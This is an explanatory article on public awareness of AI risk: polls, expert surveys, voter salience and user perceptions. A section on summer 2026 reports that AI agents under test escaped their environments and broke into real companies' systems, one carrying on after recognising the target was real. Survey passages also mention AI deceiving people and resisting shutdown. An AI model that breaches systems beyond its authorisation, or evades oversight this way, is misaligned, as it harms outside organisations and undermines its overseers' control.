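# Public awareness of AI risk, and what users, policymakers and industry do about it

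## What does awareness of AI risk mean, and why might it affect safety?

Public awareness of AI risk is what people outside the AI industry know about the harm advanced AI may do, and how much they worry about it. Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors. The best known are OpenAI's GPT models, which run ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. These models write text and code, answer scientific questions and, as agents, carry out tasks on a computer with little human supervision. Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in their daily lives, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

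Public awareness of AI risk matters partly because it may change how safe AI systems are. Each developer decides how much to invest in safety, meaning the money, staff and computing power it commits and the delays it accepts to reduce the harm its systems may do. Some people argue that commercial self-interest already leads companies to invest enough. Others expect companies to invest too little unless customers, voters or governments demand more, and people rarely demand protection from a danger they have not heard of.

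### The risks at issue

Misuse means using AI to cause harm. Criminals already use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, although nobody has systematic data on how often. Misuse also includes cyberattacks, and AI might help a novice make a biological weapon. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule this out.

AI can cause job loss without anyone doing anything wrong. Economists disagree about how large the losses will be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which used only evidence from before December 2025, found no effect on total employment but some decline in demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

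Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot reliably stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it. Its experts judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, repeats that judgement but cites the earlier report for it, so it adds little independent evidence about newer models. It also notes that people could lose control without any system escaping, either by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems or as AI gradually gains economic and political influence.

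Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent disaster. The term doesn't specify a cause, which could be a weapon that someone built with AI's help or a loss of control over AI. Many warnings of extinction concern superintelligence, AI that would surpass humans at nearly all intellectual tasks and does not yet exist. A person may take one of these dangers seriously and dismiss another, so a question about "AI risk" in general is hard to interpret. When Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked American adults to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about autonomous agents doing so.

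### The incidents of summer 2026

Between July and September 2026, it became public that AI agents under test at four companies had reached real outside systems without authorisation. In the best-known case, an OpenAI agent got out of its closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed only after it was over, according to Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026). Anthropic then searched the records of about 141,000 of its test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s models gained unauthorised ‘real-world’ access during testing* (2026). Meta disclosed a case on 5 August, and in September Google confirmed that a Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. The Anthropic,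 Meta and Google tests all involved the same outside security firm, Irregular, and in each of them a mistake had given the model internet access, whereas OpenAI's agent found its own way out. Some models stopped once they recognised that the target was real, and at least one carried on. None of these cases fits the stricter definition of loss of control, since each intrusion ended, but they gave the public and lawmakers concrete events to react to.

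### What specialists worry about

Expert opinion does not provide a standard for judging whether the public worries too much or too little about AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 AI risks between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds, each member sees the others' anonymous ratings and reasons and may revise their own answers.

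Each specialist chose the three risks that most concerned them for the next five years. Only 26.8 percent of the panel picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Concentration of power followed at 23.5 percent, disinformation at 22.1 percent, and dangerous AI capabilities and the loss of a shared picture of reality at 21.6 percent each. If the choices had been spread evenly across all 24 risks, each would have received 12.5 percent, about half the leading share. The specialists also rated severity separately, and those ratings did not always match their choices. For example, overreliance on AI ranked eighth among top concerns but twentieth by severity.

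The experts also differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes are. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no further precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses, which is far short of extinction. Even assuming cost-effective precautions, the average was at least 5 percent for every risk, so someone who sees no danger disagrees with this panel. But the panel is not a neutral sample of opinion. Some members volunteered, 79 percent came from Europe or North America, and they estimated severity only in fields where they claimed expertise. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts, and that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised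 forecasters do.

It is therefore fair to test whether people know the facts, such as what happened at Hugging Face, but much harder to judge whether they worry the right amount or about the right things.

### Four senses of awareness

Polls and the news stories about them often run together four different things.

*Having heard* of a risk is the least demanding form of awareness. A pollster can name the risk and ask whether respondents have heard of it, though some will say yes to avoid seeming ignorant. An open question that does not mention AI, such as one about the greatest dangers facing the country, is a harder test. Anyone who names AI in reply shows unprompted awareness.

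*Understanding* a risk means being able to say roughly how the harm would happen and what might prevent it. A survey needs questions with right and wrong answers to measure this. Asking people how well informed they feel is a poor substitute.

*Concern* means saying one is worried when a question names the risk. Respondents give up nothing by saying this, and the same person can report being very concerned about AI, inflation, crime and the climate in a single survey.

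*Salience* is how high an issue ranks among everything a person cares about, for instance when voting. Since this is a ranking, only a few issues can be near the top.

Suppose a bus driver saw a headline about the Hugging Face break-in. She has heard of the risk but couldn't explain what the agent did or why nobody at OpenAI noticed. She tells a pollster she is very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but in November she chooses her senator based on healthcare costs. Her brother, who maintains computer networks, followed the case closely and can explain it better than most journalists. He sees it as a fault that engineers will fix. He is less worried than she is, and AI doesn't affect his vote either.

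National polls show the same gap between concern and salience. In late September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73 percent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A month later, Saad (2026) reported for Gallup in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities. The polls used different samples and questions, and their results are compatible.

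Poll results depend as much on who answers as on what the pollster asks. In a probability sample, the pollster draws respondents at random from the whole population. Many online panels instead consist of volunteers, who may differ from other people, for example in how much they use AI, even after the pollster weights the results by age or education.

### How awareness could raise safety investment

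If customers know that one company's AI system is safer and choose it for that reason, a company that neglects safety loses sales. For this to work, customers must know how the products differ, because general concern about AI does not help them choose between two chatbots. Customers are also more likely to exert this pressure over harm to themselves, such as a false answer or a leaked document, than over harm to strangers. A business that runs AI agents on its own network has an obvious interest in keeping them within bounds, and it may have the staff to check that they stay there.

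Voters could press lawmakers to make safety compulsory. A rule would also bind competitors, so a careful company would not need to fear being overtaken by a careless one. Salience matters because politicians can safely ignore a worry that decides no votes. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech report that draws on the Washington Post, describes AI and data centres as important issues in many races of the 2026 midterm elections, including those for Ohio's governor and for Senate seats in Ohio and Michigan. However, much of the public anger is about data centre construction, and a candidate can respond to it by opposing a project without mentioning safety tests.

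Lawmakers may also react to an event before voters do. After OpenAI's disclosure, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for mandatory independent testing and mandatory disclosure of safety incidents, according to Patria.cz's *Autonomní agent AI se při bezpečnostním testu vymkl kontrole, uvedla OpenAI*. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that a group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents on the case.

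Companies could also act out of fear for their reputation. For that, it may be enough that many people hear of a failure, whether or not they understand it. These people include investors, officials and a company's own staff. O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that in late July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support ways to "deliberately pace" AI development.

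A company that worries about its reputation has a motive to be careful, but also a motive to keep quiet, because only problems that become known can hurt it. Economists call it information asymmetry when a seller knows more about a product's safety than the buyer or the regulator. Google's case is an example. According to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), Irregular told Google about the May break-ins at the end of July, and Google made them public only in mid-September, when the Wall Street Journal asked. Google said the break-ins had caused no harm and so did not warrant disclosure. Whatever the reason, customers and lawmakers could not take the break-ins into account during those weeks. Developers do not always know about such incidents themselves. Anthropic found its own three cases only when it went back through old tests.

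### The claim that developers need no outside pressure

A rival view holds that developers have enough reason to invest in safety regardless of what the public knows. A system that ignores its instructions is a bad product, a security breach can lead to lawsuits, and a disaster would harm the people who run AI companies along with everyone else. Companies have also made voluntary safety commitments, which no law enforces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. If this view is right, polls on AI risk are of little use for predicting how safe AI systems will be.

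The main objection rests on the idea of an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a transaction. The usual example is a factory that pollutes a river and pays nothing to the towns downstream. Hugging Face was in a similar position to those towns in July, when it had to deal with a break-in that came out of another company's product test. Saeri and colleagues' panel saw the same pattern across most of the 24 risks. It rated AI users and the wider public as the most vulnerable, and the developers of general-purpose AI, together with governments, regulators and standards bodies, as the most responsible for prevention. A developer that slows down for safety bears the full cost of the delay, while most of the benefit goes to others. The panel's ratings are opinions about who is exposed, and they do not measure what any company spends. The panel also rated developers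 themselves as moderately to highly vulnerable, which Saeri and colleagues attribute to lawsuits, damage to reputation and action by regulators.

Courts can order a company to pay damages, which makes it bear part of the external cost it caused. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, which lawyers and economists call the judgment-proof problem. A company worth $50 billion loses at most $50 billion, whether an accident does $60 billion of harm or $6 trillion.

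## How many people know about the risks, and how much do they care?

In a small online survey, about a third of American respondents named AI when asked for possible causes of human extinction. In 2026 polls that mentioned the danger in the question, between 45 and 73 percent said they were concerned, depending on the wording and the month. Far fewer count AI among the issues that matter most to them. Most of this polling is American, and much of it comes from organisations that campaign on AI or sell it.

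### Who names AI unprompted?

The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* tracks unprompted awareness of existential risk ("xrisk") from AI. The Observatory, a non-profit that wants more people to know about such risks, asks Americans to list three events, from most to least probable, that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. It counts anyone who writes AI, "robots" or "computers" as aware, but considers "technology" too vague to count. The share rose from 7 percent in December 2022 to 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024, 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent in the latest wave, in 2026. The Observatory suspects that faster AI progress, the summer's incidents and the press coverage they received caused the last rise.

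Each wave had only 300 respondents, so chance alone can move the result by several points. The usual way to judge a change between two samples is to work out its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary if the pollster repeated both surveys many times. For shares of 24 and 34 percent it is

√(0.24 × 0.76 / 300 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 300) ≈ 0.037,

or 3.7 percentage points. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which is about 7 points here. The true rise could therefore lie anywhere between about 3 and 17 points. Awareness very probably went up, but nobody can tell from these samples whether it went up a little or a lot.

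The same calculation for the change from 12 to 15 percent between April 2023 and April 2024 gives anything from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 8, so there may have been no change. For the whole period, from 7 to 34 percent, the interval is a rise of about 21 to 33 points, which chance alone could not plausibly produce. The Observatory thinks awareness is now growing faster, but calls this speculative. That caution is justified, because a rise of 3 points since December 2025 would be no faster per month than the rise of 9 points over the previous 20 months.

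The formula accounts only for random sampling error. The Observatory recruited its respondents on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and these people may see more news about AI than others do. If so, every figure in the series is too high. The trend would still be roughly right if the people on Prolific have not changed much since 2022. The Observatory adds that some respondents did not take the questions seriously and that some answers contradicted each other. Otto, who reported the December 2025 wave, did not consider the 24 percent very meaningful by itself, and he thought majority support for regulation aimed specifically at preventing extinction was still unlikely.

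Another reason not to read 34 percent as the share of Americans who fear extinction through AI is that the question asks for three events. A person who finds human extinction far-fetched will still try to name three, so writing "AI" on the third line shows that the idea came to mind, but not necessarily that the person fears it.

When YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 American adults in August 2025 to pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list of eleven, 16 percent chose robots or AI. Nuclear war led with 55 percent, followed by climate change with 34 percent, a pandemic with 26 percent and an asteroid with 22 percent. A list reminds people of AI, but also of other threats, such as asteroids and volcanoes. YouGov has asked a similar question in Britain since 2016. Its *There has been a 10pt increase* puts the British share choosing AI at 5 percent in 2016, 7 percent in February 2022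 and 17 percent about 15 months later. ChatGPT came out between the last two polls, and AI was the only threat on the list that more people chose in the later one.

### How much do people understand?

Almost all American adults have heard of AI in general. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports two waves of a survey of American adults, with 1,330 respondents in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. The survey uses a probability sample, so its figures deserve more weight than those from volunteer panels. In the second wave, 5 percent had heard nothing about AI and 76 percent had heard at least a moderate amount.

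Such self-reports are not very reliable, as Annenberg's data show. Most respondents took part in both waves, four months apart, and the correlation between their two answers on how much they had heard was 0.56, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their place relative to the others. News in those months could have changed some answers, but some of the change probably comes from people interpreting "a lot" differently the second time.

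Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes an online survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The survey tried to measure knowledge directly by having respondents say whether AI could already do each of 16 things. Many knew that AI can translate and recommend films, and that it cannot run a successful company. Just under half knew that it can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can take steps to avoid being switched off. At least 12 answers were right for 24 percent of respondents, 8 to 11 for 61 percent, and 7 or fewer for 15 percent.

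People who scored higher were more worried. In the top group, 79 percent considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop "superhuman AI", compared with 48 percent in the bottom group. Part of this link may come from the test itself rather than from knowledge leading to concern. People earn points for believing that AI deceives people and resists being switched off, and those who believe this are also likely to find AI dangerous. A sceptic who doubts that present systems "deceive" anyone in the ordinary sense of the word loses a point, though that may be a considered view.

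Respondents' confidence in their knowledge was a poor predictor of their test scores. Bryson Gillette found that respondents who described their knowledge as advanced or expert often held views similar to those of low scorers. For example, 46 percent of the self-described experts and 39 percent of the low scorers supported unrestricted development.

### Concern when the question names the danger

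Since 2023, YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race". In April 2023, 19 percent of 20,810 adults were very concerned and 27 percent were somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). By November, the figures were 18 and 25 percent among 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023). The combined share had fallen to 36 percent at the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs, but YouGov reported an increase during 2025. In the spring of 2026, 18 percent were very concerned and 27 percent were somewhat concerned, almost the same as in April 2023 (YouGov, 2026).

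| Date | Name AI as a possible cause of extinction (Existential Risk Observatory) | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | |
| April 2023 | 12% | 46% |
| November 2023 | | 43% |
| April 2024 | 15% | |
| November–December 2024 | | 36% |
| December 2025 | 24% | |
| March–April 2026 | | 45% |
| Later in 2026 | 34% | |

In the years after April 2023, the share of people who think of AI unprompted doubled, while the share who say they worry when asked did not grow. The two series use different panels, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that publicity has mostly made an existing worry come to mind more easily. The last survey in YouGov's series was taken before the summer of 2026, so it doesn't show whether the incidents worried people who weren't worried before.

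Quinnipiac's 73 percent, from after those incidents, is 28 points higher than YouGov's figure from the spring. Some of the gap may be a real change in opinion, but the wording also differs, and Quinnipiac's "could threaten" is much easier to agree with than YouGov's "will cause the end". YouGov also offered a "not sure" option, which 18 percent chose. A poll without that option pushes some of those people towards a view they would not have volunteered.

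### How wording, panel and sponsor move the numbers

YouGov's question is ambiguous, and a larger sample would not fix that. People asked "How concerned are you about the possibility" might answer based on how likely they think the outcome is, or on how bad it would be. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can truthfully answer "very concerned" because extinction would be so bad.

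Respondents also give answers that are hard to reconcile. In March 2026, YouGov found that 41 percent were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. A few weeks later, the figure for AI was 45 percent. AI is a technology, so at least as many people should worry about technology in general as about AI. The difference is within the margin of error, but the polls give no sign that more people worry about technology in general. A Yahoo/YouGov poll of 1,770 adults in October 2025, which Android Central covered, found that most Americans thought it likely that AI would one day destroy humanity. In the same poll, 61 percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least one respondent in ten must have said both. The two answers are compatible, since a person could destroy humanity with an AI-designed weapon, but few respondents are likely to have worked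 this out before answering.

Public concern can be hard to summarise even when surveys ask for a number. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, describes an earlier survey in which it asked Americans how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100. The median answer was around 15 percent, but the most common answer was around 1 percent. Both statistics are correct, yet newspapers could use them to support opposite headlines.

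A sponsor rarely needs to tamper with survey results to influence them, because it can choose what to ask, what to explain first and how to group the answers. In the Bryson Gillette survey for the Future of Life Institute, for example, respondents read a description of superhuman AI before answering questions about it, including the claim that many researchers believe such systems could follow expert-level AI "within months or even weeks". The description mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks, but most respondents had probably never considered such rapid change before reading it.

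The survey's best-known figure is that 64 percent of adults are "not bought in" on developing superhuman AI. This group consists of the 30 percent who thought nobody should ever develop it and those who would allow it once its makers had confirmed it was safe and controllable. Only 16 percent wanted development to go ahead as normal business or as fast as possible. But about two thirds of Americans also did not choose a permanent ban, so campaigners for and against regulation could each quote a true figure from the same data.

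Anthropic has a different stake, because it sells AI and its reputation depends partly on appearing careful with it. For Anthropic (2026), YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 or over in November and December 2025. Respondents flagged which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally, then rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted anyone who chose the second point, "somewhat worried", or higher. That threshold is low, but the list also made it easy to pass over a harm. For 17 of the 20 harms, including AI "going rogue", most people said they were not worried. The other three were everyday harms. Every harm worried at least a quarter of respondents. So between a quarter and a half of Americans were worried about rogue AI when it was listed with 19 other harms, whereas a question only about human survival got 73 percent ten months later.

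The size of Anthropic's sample does little to solve this problem. Anthropic reports a margin of error of 0.6 points, compared with 3.8 points for YouGov's spring poll of 1,099 adults, but both drew on YouGov's panel of volunteers. If people on that panel differ from other Americans in ways that weighting does not correct, a larger sample only measures the panel's opinion more precisely.

### Which dangers worry people most

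Americans worry more about harms they can picture in daily life than about extinction. In Anthropic's survey, 64 percent were worried about job loss, 56 percent about people becoming unable to think for themselves and 52 percent about misinformation. Criminal use, surveillance and terrorism each worried more people than AI going rogue. YouGov found the same order of priorities in spring 2026, when 63 percent were very concerned about misleading fake video and audio, 57 percent about a decline of human oversight in decisions and 44 percent about harmful weapons. Only 18 percent were very concerned about the end of the human race.

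The share of adults who expect AI to reduce the number of job opportunities rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). In a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults by Pew Research Center (2025), half expected AI to worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships, and 5 percent expected AI to improve it.

People expect AI to do harm in some areas and good in others. Annenberg asked what effect AI would have in 13 areas over ten years. Sixty-nine percent expected it to harm personal privacy and 6 percent expected it to help, and the balance was almost as negative for children's safety online and for jobs. But 57 percent expected AI to help medical research, and 16 percent expected it to do harm there. Many worried voters would lose something they want if politicians stopped AI altogether.

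In 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more Americans than AI did. The public ranks AI risks differently from the specialists in Saeri and colleagues' study, who put weapons and cyberattacks ahead of jobs.

### Does AI decide votes?

The gap between people's concern about AI and the priority they give it is clearest in a poll of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument, an online magazine, ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

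If 27 percent of voters expected human extinction and 25 percent expected it without ranking AI highly, then only about 2 percent did both, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. About 4 percent of all voters ranked AI highly without expecting extinction, or roughly one in eighteen of the remaining 73 percent. Rounding makes both ratios imprecise, but voters who expected extinction seem to have been hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a priority.

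In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44 percent of registered voters said in October that AI was very important to their vote in the congressional elections. That looks much higher than the figure in the other poll, largely because Pew asked about 16 issues one at a time and let respondents call as many as they liked very important. Based on the sum of the percentages, the average voter did so for about eight. AI came eleventh, just behind gun policy and far behind the economy at 84 percent. The two polls measure salience too differently to show whether the summer's incidents made AI more important to voters.

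Other polls around the 3 November election point the same way. An AP-NORC survey found that voters were much more concerned about the economy and living costs than about AI, as EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported on the eve of the vote. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, was more excited about a Bryson Gillette poll of 1,000 registered voters at the end of September. In that poll, 58 percent opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61 percent believed that humans would keep little or no control over it. These are strong views, but neither finding indicates that voters chose a candidate because of them.

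After the election, Sacred Heart University and GreatBlue Research polled voters in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey. More than seven in ten were concerned about misleading political content made with AI, and more than half thought they had seen political content that used AI during the campaign, according to WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (2026). Republicans and Democrats were similarly concerned. The three states are wealthier and more Democratic than the country as a whole, and respondents who thought they had seen AI content may be mistaken. This poll, too, measures concern, in this case about harm to elections rather than danger to life.

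### Why does so much concern carry so little weight?

People's stated concern about extinction may not be real. Telling a pollster that extinction is likely has no consequences, and a person who had never thought about the matter may simply react to an alarming phrase. The Argument's figures fit this explanation well, since a sincere belief that AI will probably kill everyone ought to affect a person's priorities. The odd combinations of answers in the Yahoo/YouGov poll also fit it. But people do not answer at random. When Annenberg asked the same respondents twice what effect AI would have on the country, the correlation between their answers was 0.64, which indicates a fairly stable attitude about AI in general, though not necessarily about extinction.

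Jain favours another explanation, that the danger remains theoretical until people notice it in their own lives. He compares it with abortion, where polls before 2022 did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans, because voters reacted only once it had happened. As a smaller example, voters in his poll opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two that already use AI most. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI a leading issue.

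Answers about personal consequences support this view. In YouGov's poll from the spring of 2026, 61 percent expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19 percent expected it to affect their own lives a lot. Sixty-four percent thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country, while 36 percent of employed people were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay. Just 2 percent said this had already happened to them.

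Voters do react to AI when part of the industry is built near them, and data centres provide the best test of this. Between Annenberg's two waves, opposition to building new ones locally rose from 49 to 61 percent, an increase of 12 points (95 percent interval about 7 to 17). Over the same four months, the share who thought the government did too little to regulate AI barely changed. Pew Research Center found that 61 percent of voters disliked leaders who supported data centres nearby and 8 percent liked them. Power use and pollution are part of the reason, and PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports growing concern about AI's effect on the environment.

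The third possibility is that voters care but have no way to express it, because neither party offers them a distinct choice. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, describes a New York Times/Siena poll from September in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI. Yet 54 percent of people supporting Democratic candidates told Pew Research Center that AI was very important to their vote, compared with 34 percent of those supporting Republicans. If voters associated AI safety with one party, that party would normally be both more trusted on the issue and supported by the people who care about it most. This explanation is the hardest to test with national polls, because a test would require a race in which two candidates clearly disagreed about safety rules and a survey of whether that changed anyone's vote.

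The evidence fits the distance explanation best, mainly because opinion on data centres moved so fast, but it does not rule out the others. Some of the people who call extinction likely are surely just being agreeable, and voters can easily forget a worry that no candidate mentions when they vote.

### What people want done

Large majorities of Americans want more regulation of AI, even when the question is carefully balanced. Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount. In February and March, 65 percent said too little, and in June and July 68 percent did, a change within the margin of error. Only 8 percent said too much. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say too little, but 58 percent of Republicans also said this in the summer. The second wave ended on 19 July, before most of the summer's incidents became public, so those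 incidents cannot explain the result.

This figure is probably the most reliable on the subject, but it is vague. A respondent who wants the government to do more may be thinking of children's privacy, fake videos or job losses. When Anthropic asked about specific fields, majorities wanted more than a minimal government role only in privacy and child safety. When it asked how to make sure that AI serves humanity, 47 percent put legal liability for AI companies among their top three choices, 44 percent chose putting safety before growth, and 27 percent chose slowing AI development for the sake of safety. Only 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how to develop and use the technology.

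Percentages are far higher in polls about specific measures against loss of control. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a survey of 1,007 likely voters from volunteer online panels on 10 and 11 June. The institute polls on AI policy to inform policymakers and the public. Of the respondents, 86 percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 6 percent disagreed. 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

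A real law would have less support than these figures suggest. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster presents, a habit known as acquiescence bias. More importantly, the statement about the off switch mentions only a benefit, and not what the switch would cost, who could press it or what would happen to a hospital that relied on the system. The institute acknowledges that the question specified no mechanism, and that an "off switch" could mean controls built into computer chips, a way to withdraw access to a model or cutting the power to a data centre. A voter who agreed with the statement might reject any of these once a company explained what it would cost.

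Forced choices are a better test because respondents have to give something up. The institute used several, two of which included a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, to last until research proved them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 to 17 percent, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 to 21 percent. Support for the ban therefore depended on the alternative, and neither 63 nor 21 percent is the "true" level.

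The same effect was smaller for local data centres. Support for banning them was 57 percent when the alternative was a data centre with no special rules for AI, and 38 percent when the alternative included safety and transparency rules and help for workers. EconoTimes mentions another poll in which 72 percent opposed an AI data centre in their community. A mayor who saw only that figure might conclude that no conditions could make one acceptable.

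Even forced-choice questions can be worded to favor one answer. In the institute's most popular pairing, 78 percent chose mandatory standards and 8 percent chose no regulation. But the description of the standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, while the alternative left users responsible for any illegal activity. Few people seem likely to prefer that alternative. The choice between compulsory and voluntary government review of the most capable models is closer to what lawmakers discuss, and 65 percent still chose compulsory review, compared with 22 percent for voluntary review.

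Wording matters just as much for the dispute over whether Congress should stop states from passing their own AI laws. When YouGov asked people whether they supported or opposed this, 31 percent supported it, 40 percent opposed it and 30 percent were unsure. The AI Policy Institute offered three options, including a compromise that would let states act until Congress passed its own law. Half chose the compromise, and 16 percent chose to bar states from regulating AI. The compromise attracted people who would otherwise have had to choose a side or say they were unsure. When Annenberg asked who should take the lead, 52 percent said the federal government, 15 percent said the states and a third were not sure. People can want the federal government to lead and still want states to act in the meantime, but a lobbyist could cite the Annenberg figure as if it showed support for overruling the states.

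### Preferences in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025, and had them weigh several aims at once. In each country, respondents agreed on average that AI needs regulation. Agreement was highest in China, Britain and the United States and lowest in South Africa and India.

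The main part was a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between packages whose features vary at random. Each package was a plan for regulating AI that put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one affects the choice, averaged over the other two. Respondents also cannot just agree with everything. Someone who cares about safety but dislikes government authority might have had to choose between a safety plan run by a government and an innovation plan run by companies.

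People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a plan that put safety first than one that put innovation first. They chose the safety plans roughly 56 percent of the time and the innovation plans 44 percent, compared with the even split expected if they had been indifferent. This is a clear preference, about four times as large as the effect of either other feature. It is not directly comparable to the 86 percent for an off switch, which measures something different. Other features and indifference often outweighed the preference for safety, so the result does not mean that 44 percent of people oppose safety.

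The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. In China it pointed in the same direction but was not statistically significant. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may care more about growth driven by technology. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Countries differed even more over who should be in charge. Americans, Britons, Chinese and Germans preferred governments to technology companies, Brazilians leaned slightly towards the companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Five countries favoured international over national regulation. The other two, China and the United States, are the countries that lead in AI. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

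People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally put more weight on safety, while left or right political views made no difference. Respondents with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job put less weight on it. The samples came from commercial online panels and matched each country's population by age, gender and education, but they excluded people without internet access, who are numerous in India and South Africa. The experiment covered AI in the workplace, policing and war, so it shows that people in several countries lean towards safety when they have to choose, but not how much they would give up to prevent loss of control or extinction.

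## What do users of AI systems notice, and do they choose safer ones?

People who use chatbots notice wrong answers but seldom think of problems that begin before an answer appears. They sometimes switch products on principle. In early 2026, many Americans deleted ChatGPT over a military contract, and its rival Claude kept growing for months. That protest had more to do with war and surveillance than with AI escaping human control. When AI agents broke out of their tests that summer, app data showed no similar shift.

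### What users notice

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 American adults in August 2025 for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. They wrote 24 short stories about an invented chatbot called Waso, two for each of 12 kinds of failure, and had eight specialists in responsible AI check them. Each participant read one story. Half got a version that stopped before anything went wrong, and said what they thought might go wrong. The others read about the failure and judged how likely something similar was in real life. In one story, the reader is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy, and in the longer version Waso suggests a recipe with a cereal that contains nuts.

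Of the people who read an unfinished story, 27.8 percent predicted a poor-quality answer and 26.7 percent predicted made-up information (hallucination). Few mentioned deliberate misuse, how developers collect data, or how little companies say about what their systems cannot do. Before reading the story, participants had given their general opinion of AI's abilities, and 54.8 percent wrote only good things, including one who considered AI "non biased and fact based".

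The study's design explains some of the gaps. Most stories asked readers to imagine themselves using the chatbot, and people who picture themselves asking for a recipe are unlikely to think of criminals using it. When a story did include misuse or careless use, readers tended to find it more likely than a technical fault. Everyone who read about pupils handing in AI-written essays called that very likely, although only about 20 people read each version. People therefore seem to recognise misuse when they see it but not to think of it on their own, much as with extinction in the polls.

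The setting of a story influenced the harms people foresaw more than the type of failure did. Li and colleagues classify both the nut recipe and a wrong answer to a trivia question as failures of common sense, but the recipe made people think of injury, while the trivia answer made them think of false beliefs. One participant had asked AI for recipes before but would not do so for an allergic guest. Users like this protect themselves by deciding when to rely on a chatbot, which they can do without knowing how developers differ.

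When asked who should deal with AI's potential harms, 48.9 percent of this group of experienced users mentioned governments and regulators, 46.7 percent mentioned AI companies and 11.6 percent mentioned users. Participants could name more than one, and 29.5 percent described the task as shared. They mostly wanted users to check answers, and wanted companies and governments to deal with safeguards and data collection.

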